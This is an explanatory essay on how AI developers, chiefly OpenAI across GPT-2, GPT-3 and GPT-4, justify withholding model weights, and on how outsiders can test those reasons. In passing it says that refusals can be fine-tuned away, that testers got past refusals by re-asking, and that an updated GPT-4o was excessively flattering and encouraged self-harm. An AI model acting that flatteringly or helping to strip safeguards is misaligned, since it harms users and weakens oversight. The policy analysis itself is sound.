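# How frontier AI developers publicly justify withholding model weights

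## What it means to withhold weights, and how a stated reason can be tested

An AI model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns a request into an answer, so anyone who has the weights has the model. Most frontier companies, meaning those whose models are among the most capable at a given time, keep their weights private and sell access to their models over the internet. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and, more recently, Meta do this with their leading models. Others, including the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, have published the weights of strong models for anyone to download.

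Since 2019, the companies that withhold weights have publicly given several reasons for doing so. Those reasons also matter for public policy, because governments are still deciding whether open-weight models need stricter rules or deserve exemptions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by more than 100 experts, treats that question as unsettled (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026).

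"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". It means only that anyone can download the weights. The training data and training code usually stay private, and the licence may restrict what people do with the model.

### What a holder of the weights can do

A user of a hosted model sends text to the developer's computers and gets text back. The developer can log the exchange, run it through filters and close the user's account. Someone who has downloaded the weights runs the model on their own or rented machines, and the developer sees nothing. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) mention one partial exception: a cloud company that hosts an open model knows which model its customers are running, and could agree to watch for abuse.

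Filters that sit outside the model are trivial for a holder of the weights to switch off. Refusals are a little harder, since the developer trains them into the weights, but a holder can train them out again. This is fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and it can add abilities as well as remove inhibitions. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Sometimes not even that is necessary. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gave hacking tasks to DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused. The testers simply asked again, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

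A downloaded model is also permanent. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, outside testers found it excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and the company restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published later that year and could not recall, because other people had copies. Permanence can also help researchers. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, point out that hosted models change and disappear while researchers are studying them. When researchers tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers, scores for the June 2023 versions differed by as much as 60% from scores for the versions of three months earlier. OpenAI has since retired both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the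 work on them.

Few people can run and fine-tune the very largest models themselves, because it takes a lot of computing power and skill. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) observes that one competent group is enough to strip the safeguards and upload the result for everybody else. Some of its authors work at Z.ai, which publishes its own weights, so the point does not come from a source hostile to open weights. Withholding weights does not rule out such tampering either, because several closed developers sell fine-tuning as a service, and researchers have used such services to override safeguards on hosted models.

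### From fully closed to fully open

Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access. In the table, an API is an interface that lets outside software send requests to a model on the developer's computers.

| Level of access | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|
| Fully closed (Google's Flamingo) | Nothing directly |
| Hosted access (Midjourney v7) | Use the model through one particular application |
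| API access (Anthropic's Claude 4) | Send requests from other software |
| API access to fine-tuning (OpenAI's GPT-5) | Adapt the model, on the developer's terms |
| Open-weight (Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek R1) | Download the weights and run the model |
| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions (BLOOM) | Also run the training code, within the licence |
| Fully open | Use, alter and share all of it without restriction |

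People usually call the top four rows of the table "closed". A developer can move down the table at any time, but once it reaches the fifth row, it cannot return to the first four.

The table has no row for changes in access over time, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) counted "gradual or staged access" as a separate level. The phrase covers two different practices. In a staged release, the developer publishes the weights of smaller models before those of larger ones, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. In staged access, the developer keeps the weights and gradually lets more people use the model. This second practice draws heavily on *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), which described controlled, arm's-length use of an AI system as an alternative to handing over the software. Staged access can end in publication. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.ai, citing dual-use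 risks, first let vetted security partners test its model GLM-5.3, then opened the API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

"We cannot publish the weights" is an argument about the difference between the fourth and fifth rows. It does not explain why a developer refuses fine-tuning or limits a model to a few dozen partners, so those choices need separate reasons.

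### Five kinds of reason, and what each needs

**Misuse.** The developer argues that published weights would help people do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making biological weapons. This justifies withholding only if three conditions hold. The model must be dangerous once someone has removed its safeguards, the people who would abuse it must have no comparable model to download instead, and the safeguards on the hosted version must stop a good share of them. Developers tend to pass over the last condition. Bengio and colleagues find that attackers still get past the safeguards of current models at a high rate.

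**Revenue.** Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the developer needs customers to pay for it. The premise is that they would pay less, or pay someone else, if the weights were public. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that closed weights generally sustain the price of commercial AI. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) offers some market evidence, citing a finding that the shares of open and closed models in one marketplace move with their relative price and ability, as expected if they compete. The price differences can be large. A long hacking exercise that cost AISI about $85 to run on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 would have cost an estimated $46 on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which got about as far, and $1.19 on DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which did not get as far. This is probably the easiest of the five premises to accept, but it is also the least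 likely to impress people with no financial stake in the developer.

**Competition.** A developer may withhold weights because a rival would gain from them. If the rival is a company, the argument assumes that the weights would give it knowledge or savings it could not get as cheaply elsewhere. Withholding gives only partial protection, because a rival can train its own model on the hosted model's outputs. This method, called distillation, transfers some ability without access to the weights. If the rival is a state, the argument also assumes that the state's gain would be dangerous and that a licence would not prevent it. The claim about licences has some support. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military projects used Meta's models although the licence forbade it. The argument is weaker, however, if that state's own companies already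 publish models nearly as good.

**Weight security.** A developer may say that it must guard the weights against theft. This depends on one of the other reasons, because a developer would not need to guard weights it was willing to publish. A thief could do anything with stolen weights that the public could do with published ones, so a company that withholds weights because they are dangerous ought to spend heavily on protecting them. Its security spending is therefore a test of how seriously it takes the danger. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. If so, withholding keeps weights from criminals and hobbyists more reliably than from the states that developers say they fear.

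A developer who cites **staged access** presents the restriction as temporary. A small group uses the model first, everyone learns from it, and access then widens. This assumes that early use reveals something relevant to the next step, and that there will be a next step. Irreversibility supports waiting, because published weights can't be recalled and a developer who waits can still publish later. But that will be equally true every year, so staged access can justify waiting indefinitely unless the developer names a condition for widening access and says whether access will ever include the weights.

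### Marginal risk

The misuse reason depends on a comparison, and Kapoor and colleagues gave that comparison its standard form. They define the marginal risk of an open model as the extra risk it creates for society relative to a baseline that the analyst chooses and states, such as existing technology or closed models. They propose six steps for assessing it. The analyst names the threat and who would carry it out, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence of what open models add, asks how easily new defences could deal with the added risk, and lists the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete.

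Estimates of marginal risk differ a lot by threat. As of early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made such images far easier to produce and good defences were hard to think of.

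The effect of publishing a model's weights can depend more on what open models can already do than on the model itself. AISI uses a set of 70 short hacking tasks. If a closed model solves 50 of them and the best open model solves 30, publishing the closed model's weights would put 20 more tasks within reach of anyone with the hardware. If, a few months later, another company publishes a model that solves 49, publishing the first model would add only one task, even though its capabilities haven't changed.

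Something close to this happened in 2026. AISI found that GLM-5.2, published in June, did about as well on these tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier, though it was closer to seven months behind on longer simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the research group's measurements, shows open models trailing by about four months overall in May 2026, and by six to seven months on hacking in October. If gaps of that size persist, a misuse argument that rests on marginal risk will hold for only months. They may not persist, and AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that it had seen in two closed models that April.

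OpenAI's researchers wrote in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that they gave this kind of comparison more importance for open weights than in the company's earlier releases.

The concept still has problems. One is that small additions accumulate. If ten companies in turn each publish a model that solves two more tasks than the last, each can truthfully say it added little, but together they have added 20 tasks. Bengio and colleagues raise this problem, which makes "someone else already published one" a weaker defence of openness than it sounds. Another problem is that the relevant ability is what a skilled attacker could get out of the weights after fine-tuning, which is harder to measure than what the model does on release day. Kapoor and colleagues also say that their method does not settle whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits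 of openness and the downsides of staying closed.

### Judging a reason from outside

Outsiders cannot see a company's motives. Courts have the same difficulty with prosecutors and officials, and the signs they rely on carry over fairly well to companies. In *Foster v. Chatman* (2016), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether prosecutors had removed black jurors for the reasons they gave. According to the official summary on FindLaw, the Court treated a reason as suspect if it applied equally to a similar juror of another race whom the prosecutors accepted. It also dismissed an explanation that the state first offered 30 years after the trial. The Federalist Society's *Restoring Public Trust* reports that the Court also gave weight to shifting explanations and to the prosecution's own file.

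Three signs suggest that a developer has shaped a reason for its critics:

- The developer names or quotes the critics when it gives the reason.
- The reason first appears after the criticism. If a company had never mentioned some danger before the open letter on open weights of July 2026, and did so a week later, the timing is suggestive. It is not conclusive, because sometimes the danger is new as well.
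- The reason changes with the audience. A difference in emphasis means little, since investors ask about revenue and legislators ask about weapons. A contradiction means more.

Whether the developer acts on the reason is a separate matter, and here there are four things to look for:

- It treats like models alike. A company that publishes a small model and withholds a large one passes if the large one is more dangerous, and fails if the two are equally capable and only one of them sells.
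- The restriction ends when its condition ends. If the stated reason is marginal risk, the weights of an old model should become publishable once open models have overtaken it.
- The reason covers everything withheld. Michaelov and colleagues list much that closed developers keep back besides weights, including hidden instructions to the model and details of how it was built. Fear of misuse may explain some of that, but surely not all.
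- Private documents agree with it, where lawsuits or leaks have brought them to light.

A company does nothing wrong by failing these tests, because, unlike a government agency, it generally does not owe the public its real reasons for declining to give away its product. The tests only help readers judge how far to believe the reasons it states.

A reason offered only after criticism may still be a good one, since people often explain themselves only when asked. Whether a reason is sincere is also a separate question from whether it is sound. When the Supreme Court stopped the US government from adding a citizenship question to the 2020 census, it found the official rationale contrived. The Commerce Secretary had begun work on the question a week into his tenure, and his staff had asked other agencies to request it before turning to the voting rights rationale, according to Justia's *Department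 of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Yet Gibson Dunn's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) stresses that the Court also accepted the rationale as reasonable and reasonably explained. A company could likewise withhold weights to make money, publicly cite the risk of bioweapons, and be right about that risk.

Even an insincere reason can affect what a developer does later. Elster (1997) argues in *Alchemies of the Mind* that people who disguise their motives still end up acting differently, because being caught in an inconsistency is damaging. A developer that has publicly cited misuse as a reason to withhold weights will find it awkward to release a more dangerous model's weights later, even if that reason was insincere. Elster adds that people don't believe a justification that fits the speaker's interest too neatly, so a shrewd speaker picks one that requires a small sacrifice. This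 makes sincerity harder for outsiders to judge, because some sacrifice by the developer is weaker evidence of it than it looks.

A stated reason is hardest to test in the usual case, when a new model is both dangerous and lucrative. Every reason then favors withholding the weights, so the decision to withhold them fits each reason equally well. A developer's decision is more informative when the reasons favor different choices, as with a harmless model that still earns money, an old model that no longer does, or a dangerous model that the company would profit from giving away.

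## OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3: from staged release to paid access

At the start of 2019, AI labs normally published their language models. Google had released BERT a few months earlier, and OpenAI, then a small research lab, had published models before. On 14 February, OpenAI departed from this practice with GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given a short prompt, GPT-2 could continue it coherently for a page or more, although this often took a few tries. OpenAI announced the model in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) and released a much smaller version and a technical paper, but withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code.

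OpenAI's only stated reason for withholding the model was its fear that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, automate abusive or fake posts, and produce spam and phishing messages. It wrote that it was not sure the decision was right, and that some researchers could reproduce the model and publish it themselves. It claimed only that withholding the model would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field time to talk. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and promised to discuss it again in six months.

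The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected within the month. OpenAI had shown the full model to a few journalists before the announcement but had not offered it to academics, and it had supported its fears with a bulleted list of risks and no rigorous assessment. EFF also objected to the phrase "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw waits to publish until the vendor has fixed it. GPT-2 had no vendor and no fix, and OpenAI had set no date for publication. EFF expected delay to increase the risks, because powerful institutions would build their own versions while the public learned little about them.

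### Four models in nine months

OpenAI had not promised in February to publish the full model. It adopted what it called staged release only in May, as MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) points out. At the same time, it began sharing the larger versions with outside researchers. These two changes addressed much of EFF's complaint. OpenAI did not say it was responding to critics, but it had cited misuse before the criticism and presented the restriction as temporary only afterward.

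| 2019 | Weights published | Main argument for publishing that size |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Researchers could experiment with it |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | Partners had begun studying the risks, and several groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | It was barely more convincing than the last one, and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse |

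(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. Synced (2019) dates the last release.)

OpenAI's 2019 report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, describes the gaps between releases as time for analysing risks and benefits as the models grew. Four universities did much of this analysis. Cornell studied how easily GPT-2's text fooled people, and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon built tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect GPT-2's text after someone had fine-tuned the model.

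In August, OpenAI reported Cornell research in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign would. In later Cornell research, the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07 out of 10 for credibility, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small last increase as a reason for publishing the full model. This was a marginal-risk argument, with OpenAI's own previous release as the baseline. But the increase from 6.07 to 6.72 was more than three times as large, and OpenAI had already released the 774-million model in August, while writing that research of this kind made it generally more cautious about releasing language models.

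Middlebury researchers showed that the misuse OpenAI feared was at least feasible. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on material from four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and used it to generate propaganda for each.

Detection, the most obvious defence, was not ready. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, but said this was too low to rely on alone. In August it had estimated that a working system would need 99.9% or better. The threshold is so high because people write most text. Suppose a site gets a million posts a day, 1% of them machine-written, and a detector misclassifies 5% of each kind. It will catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts, but it will also flag 49,500 human ones.

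Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who had built an open-source version of GPT-2, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because large models were the best available tools for detecting their own output. To help researchers without releasing the weights, OpenAI had published around 250,000 samples from each model in each of its settings. When it released the full model in November, it gave easier detection as one of its reasons, which partly concedes Cohen's point.

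OpenAI's remaining finding was that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". On its own this was weak support for publishing, because OpenAI could not, as it admitted, monitor people who ran downloaded copies, and the most capable version had not been public during those months. Stronger evidence came in May 2020, when the full model had been public for half a year. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reported that OpenAI's researchers had been monitoring forums where people discuss disinformation, malware and fraud. They had found a lot of talk about misuse after GPT-2's first release, less experimentation since, and no successful deployments. The talk had risen and fallen with media coverage, so the February announcement may have attracted some of the interest in misuse that OpenAI had warned about.

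OpenAI's other motives for finishing the staged release had little to do with whether GPT-2 was safe. Although larger language models had come out since August, the company wrote that it was continuing in order to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. Jack Clark, its policy director, had told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many precedents for handling high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was setting one because none existed. The staged release was therefore at least as much practice for future releases as a precaution. People still dispute how to describe it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes a later OpenAI text that treats the caution over GPT-2 as disproportionate to the model's apparent power. Miles Brundage, who helped write the 2019 announcement and later led the company's policy research, accused OpenAI of "rewriting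 history", according to Fortune (2025).

OpenAI did well at acting on its stated reason for withholding GPT-2. It watched for signs of the harm it feared and lifted the restriction when there was still little evidence of it. Solaiman describes a case that went worse. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image model Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

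### The exchange in The Gradient

Soon after the February announcement, The Gradient, an online magazine about AI research, ran two essays that set out most of the arguments people still use. Hugh Zhang's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as engineered viruses, and deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. The essay argued that society has to restrict destructive technologies, but that deceptive ones lose most of their power once people know about them, so the best defence is publicity. Few people now trust a surprising photograph, and Zhang expected them to become similarly wary of text.

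Zhang also doubted that GPT-2 wrote well enough to be dangerous, citing a sample that named unicorns for their single horn but then gave them four. A correction to the essay weakens this point, because Zhang had linked to the wrong set of samples, and the unselected ones were closer in quality to the hand-picked ones than the essay had claimed. Zhang worried more that other labs might stop publishing if OpenAI did, and that the field would then lose the habit of sharing that had let it move so fast. Zhang was willing to accept a short delay if OpenAI committed to a release date.

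Eric Zelikman (2019), in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, replied that text is different from photographs. People mostly use pictures to support what they say in words, so a flood of fake text would do more damage. Zelikman mainly feared astroturfing, the faking of popular support, with a machine writing endless short, varied comments in favour of a cause. Zelikman saw drawbacks in every way of adapting. For instance, websites could verify every user and lose anonymity, or people could retreat into small circles they trusted.

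But Zelikman conceded that a copy of the model would probably be online within a few months whatever OpenAI did, and that the governments and large companies with most to gain from abusing it could build their own. The remaining arguments for withholding were that it gave lawmakers some time and that the field ought to practise on a model where mistakes would do little harm.

Both writers correctly expected others to copy GPT-2 quickly. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated it, and Cohen's open version existed by the end of that month. Crootof (2019) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* that another programmer, Connor Leahy, reproduced the full model but withheld it to support the new norms.

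Zhang's fear that others would follow OpenAI came partly true, and Crootof lists several who did. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the large version of their model GROVER, partly because of OpenAI's argument, and the startup AI21 Labs published only a model the same size as those already released. Crootof, a law professor who had commented on a draft of OpenAI's announcement, approved of this influence. But other organisations kept publishing, and by the end of 2022 several had released the weights of models far larger than GPT-2.

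GPT-2 did not bring the flood of fake comments. Zhang seems to have been right about this, but probably not for the reason in the essay. The threat analysts whom OpenAI consulted for the GPT-3 paper saw no change in the operations of state-backed groups. They thought language models might not be worth much investment for these groups, because nobody had convincingly shown that the models were better than existing ways of producing text, and because the models were hard to control. Nothing in their account suggests that the public had grown wary.

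Zelikman's fear also seems better founded now. OpenAI (2025), by then with far stronger models, named covert influence operations, scams and spam among the abuses it was working to prevent on its own service. Zelikman was right about the form of the misuse, too. OpenAI at first worried mainly about long misleading articles, but later thought that short posts boosting misleading content might be the greater risk.

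### Three reasons for selling access to GPT-3

Crootof warned in October 2019 of a "pretext problem," in which a developer could overstate a danger to justify secrecy that served its own interests. Eight months later, on 11 June 2020, OpenAI launched a commercial product, an API through which approved customers could send text to GPT-3. The company did not publish the weights of the model, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2.

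This time OpenAI raised the question itself. In a Q&A attached to the announcement, OpenAI (2020) asked why it had not open-sourced the models, and gave three reasons. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Many of the models were so large that hardly anyone except bigger companies could run them, and an API would let smaller companies use them. An API would also let OpenAI respond to misuse, whereas it could not adjust access to a published model that turned out to be harmful. In the same Q&A, OpenAI asked what it would do about misuse, given what it had said about GPT-2. It updated the text that September, but VentureBeat had already reported the substance of all three reasons on launch day, and suggested that the company was perhaps anticipating a backlash.

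**Revenue** was the first reason on the list, and for GPT-3 it was probably also the earliest. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI (2019) explained that its work required a lot of capital and that building a product, the obvious way to cover the cost, would change its focus. It said it would therefore license some of its technology instead, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, told Fortune (2019) that such licences were meant to fund the building of artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI had thus planned to earn money from its models for nearly a year when it opened the API, though by then it had decided to build a product after all.

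None of this shows that the misuse reason was a pretext in 2019. OpenAI gave that reason five months before it announced the licensing plan, and it published the full GPT-2 more than three months after the announcement. By November 2019, though, larger models were available and GPT-2 may not have been worth much, so OpenAI may have given up little by releasing it. OpenAI later said that it had at first viewed GPT-3 as an internal research artefact, not a production system. If so, it already meant to sell something when it began building GPT-3, but decided to sell that model only later.

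**Size** differs from OpenAI's other reasons because the claim is true but does not support withholding the weights. VentureBeat put GPT-3's memory requirement at more than 350 gigabytes, which is what 175 billion parameters need at two bytes each. The Nvidia V100 graphics processors OpenAI had used for training held at most 32 gigabytes each, so a user would have needed at least eleven of them and the skill to make them work together. Few small businesses had either. Electricity cost little by comparison, at a few cents per 100 pages of text by the GPT-3 paper's estimate.

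This is a good argument for offering an API, but a small business that cannot run the model loses nothing when OpenAI publishes the weights. It could well gain, because other companies with the hardware could host the model and compete on price. That competition would have hurt OpenAI's revenue, so the size reason supports withholding the weights only when combined with the revenue reason. The size reason is also hard to reconcile with the misuse reason. If only large companies could run GPT-3, publishing it would have helped few spammers, at least until hardware improved or someone distilled the model into a smaller one, which the GPT-3 paper mentioned as a way of cutting costs.

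Other developers soon showed that models as large as GPT-3 could be released. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) lists two models of that size whose weights became available in 2022. Meta offered OPT-175B under licence, and BigScience, a research collaboration, made BLOOM public.

OpenAI's smaller models are an even better test of its reasons for withholding weights. Four of the eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, were smaller than the GPT-2 model it had already released. Expense cannot explain why OpenAI withheld those four. The risk of misuse might explain it a little, since GPT-3 models were more capable for their size. The version with 2.7 billion parameters, when given some examples first, beat a 17-billion-parameter Microsoft model on one test of predicting the last word of a passage. But the simplest explanation is that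 OpenAI was now selling access to a family of models and did not want to give any of them away.

OpenAI's argument about **misuse** changed after GPT-2. In 2019 it named particular abuses, watched for them, and published the model when they did not appear. In 2020 it argued that nobody could predict what people would do with its models, so it felt "inherently safer" to keep access adjustable. The GPT-3 paper, which came out a few weeks before the API, had judged the threat from low- and mid-skilled actors to be "not immediate". OpenAI had treated a similar finding as a reason to release GPT-2, but it did not do so for GPT-3.

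OpenAI had some basis for treating GPT-3 differently from GPT-2. People found it hard to tell several paragraphs by GPT-3 from human writing, which the GPT-3 paper called a concerning milestone, and OpenAI expected greater reliability to attract abusers. But an argument from uncertainty can be used to withhold weights indefinitely, because evidence that a particular abuse is rare can't make every future use predictable. OpenAI named no finding that would lead it to publish GPT-3's weights.

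### What access control did

OpenAI's controls on access were strict at first. It started with a private beta and reviewed each application before the customer could launch it, asking who would use it, how open-ended it was and how the customer would deal with abuse. OpenAI was wary of applications that let anyone generate large amounts of text on any subject, and preferred those that had a human check the output or limited its length. It said it would cut off customers whose products caused harm, including harassment, deception and spam.

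Outside researchers could also study the model through the API, but they had to apply for access, which published weights would not have required. McGuffie and Newhouse, from the same Middlebury centre that had fine-tuned GPT-2, used the API to examine the model's usefulness to extremists in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020). By September 2020, tens of thousands of people had applied to OpenAI's academic programme, and the company was admitting a very limited number, with priority for work on fairness and representation.

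Nearly two years after the launch, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the company had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. Many were doing things OpenAI had not expected, or had not expected to be so common, such as promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. One of its main early precautions had been a cap on the length of generated text, but a pilot study found that such caps had little effect on how often people broke the rules. The company admitted that it had been slow to act where it had no clear policy.

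This is the episode's best evidence for withholding weights to prevent misuse. OpenAI had guessed wrong about what abusers would do, noticed, and changed its defences, which it could not have done for weights people had already downloaded. It is unclear how much harm this prevented. OpenAI gave no figure for the abusers it missed, and said only that it was exploring ways to share statistics on incidents. It also could not know how many of the hundreds it caught went elsewhere, which became easier once others published models of similar size.

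OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described abusers who combined several developers' models. One influence operation, probably Russian, had come back after an earlier disruption and was using ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators.

OpenAI kept its promise to broaden access over time. By March 2022 it had ended the waiting list, saying that it had grown more confident in its ability to detect and respond to misuse. ITPro's *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available* reported that tens of thousands of developers were using the API. OpenAI had widened access to the service, but the steps it described in 2020 did not include releasing the weights.

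### The licence to Microsoft

On 22 September 2020, three months after the API opened, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that Microsoft had licensed GPT-3. Microsoft (2020) said that it would "exclusively license" the model. OpenAI (2020) left out the word "exclusive" and assured developers that the deal would not affect their API access. Neither company said whether Microsoft would receive its own copy of the weights, although OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on a supercomputer in Microsoft's cloud and hosted the API there.

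The licence is consistent with withholding the weights to prevent misuse. Giving the model to one large company with a reputation and a legal department is very different from giving it to the whole internet, and OpenAI could hold that company to a contract. But safety does not explain why the licence was exclusive. OpenAI could have offered several vetted companies the same terms, with a somewhat greater risk of leaks. Exclusivity is valuable to a buyer, and OpenAI had told the public a year earlier that it would raise money in this way, with Microsoft as its partner. The companies also did not mention any review of Microsoft's own products like the one that every API customer had to pass.

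The deal is hardest to reconcile with OpenAI's argument about size. OpenAI had said that large models tend to benefit only larger companies, and that the API would correct this. It then gave special rights to Microsoft, one of the largest companies in the world. Small businesses kept their API access, so they were no worse off than in June. But Microsoft could put GPT-3 into its own products, while any other company had to rent it through OpenAI's service and follow OpenAI's rules. Microsoft nevertheless presented the licence as a way to democratise AI, and wrote that it wanted its platform to be available to everyone, including hobbyists.

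## GPT-4 and OpenAI's internal emails: competition as a public and a private reason

OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights but published many details about the model, including its size. When it released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it withheld those details too. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the model's scores on dozens of exams, including the bar exam, but spends only a few lines on how OpenAI built it. GPT-4 was a Transformer, the standard design for language models. OpenAI had trained it on public and licensed data to predict text, then fine-tuned it using human feedback. OpenAI declined to say more about the architecture, size, hardware, computing power, dataset or training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of models like GPT-4.

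That sentence does not mention the weights. OpenAI had been selling access to its leading language models for almost three years, and apparently no longer thought it needed to explain why it withheld them. But a company that won't disclose how many parameters a model has won't publish the parameters either, so these two reasons are the closest thing to an official explanation for withholding GPT-4's weights. Competition was new as a public reason. In 2020, OpenAI had justified its API by citing revenue, the size of the model and misuse.

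OpenAI was careful about which details of GPT-4 it withheld. Before the model finished training, OpenAI's researchers predicted its final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They trained much smaller models and fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to the results, where L is the loss, C is the computing power used in training, and c is the loss that would remain however much computing power was used. The smaller models each used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, yet the prediction was accurate. OpenAI published this work and wrote that forecasting a model's abilities is important for safety. But it scaled the chart so that GPT-4's computing power equalled 1, which let readers see that the method worked without learning how much computing power GPT-4 had needed.

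OpenAI also said it planned to give further details to outside parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. It thus conceded that secrecy had a drawback, but it did not name the advisers or give a date.

### Which reason came first

The report gives two reasons without ranking them. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder, ranked them publicly three times over roughly the next six weeks, putting competition first each time.

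Just after GPT-4's release, Sutskever told The Verge that the model had taken nearly everyone at OpenAI a very long time to develop and that many companies wanted to do the same thing (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*). He said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but he expected that to change as models became capable of more harm. He also told Fortune that OpenAI was secretive mainly because it did not want commercial rivals to replicate GPT-4 quickly, and that safety would be a reason to limit information about future, more capable models (Kahn, *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*, 2023).

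Both reporters were asking about the missing details, but at Stanford University that April, an interviewer asked about closing the models themselves, and whether safety or the need for cash from Microsoft and others had driven that decision. According to the transcript in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), Sutskever answered that capabilities were not yet high enough for safety to be the driver, and that the field was in "the competitive phase". Sutskever thought that publishing models was good at low levels of capability, because it stopped power from concentrating in the hands of those who build AI, but obviously irresponsible at some higher level. Sutskever's example of the higher level was an AI, far more capable than GPT-4, that a user could tell to set up a biological research lab, and that would then do the paperwork, rent the space, hire the technicians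 and run the experiments by itself.

Sutskever's ranking is fairly strong evidence that competition was the main reason. Safety was the more flattering explanation, and he had no obvious motive to play it down. He also gave the same ranking to a technology site, a business magazine and a university audience. But this is one person's account, and others at OpenAI may have weighed the reasons differently.

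OpenAI could have made a better safety case for withholding GPT-4's weights than Sutskever did. Kahn noted that people could use the model to help find ways to make improvised chemical weapons or explosives from household products. OpenAI had spent about six months fine-tuning GPT-4 to be safer and easier to use, and anyone with the weights could have undone the safety fine-tuning. But that case would also have needed an estimate of marginal risk, which neither Sutskever nor the technical report gave when explaining the secrecy.

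Competition is harder to separate from revenue. Sutskever did not take up the interviewer's suggestion about Microsoft's money, but OpenAI was selling GPT-4 to subscribers and businesses from the first day, and a rival that replicated it would have taken some of those customers. Investors may also have put pressure on OpenAI. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes a court filing in which Elon Musk's lawyers alleged that Microsoft had told OpenAI to generate $100 million in revenue to secure its next $10 billion. Musk was suing OpenAI, so his lawyers had reason to stress its commercial motives. If the allegation was true, OpenAI was under that pressure while it prepared GPT-4 for release.

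Critics suggested copyright as another possible reason, since a company that does not disclose its training data is harder to sue. Artists and the photo agency Getty Images were already suing makers of image models over their training data. When Vincent asked about this, Sutskever replied that training data is technology, and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. Sutskever did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could rule out having trained on pirated material.

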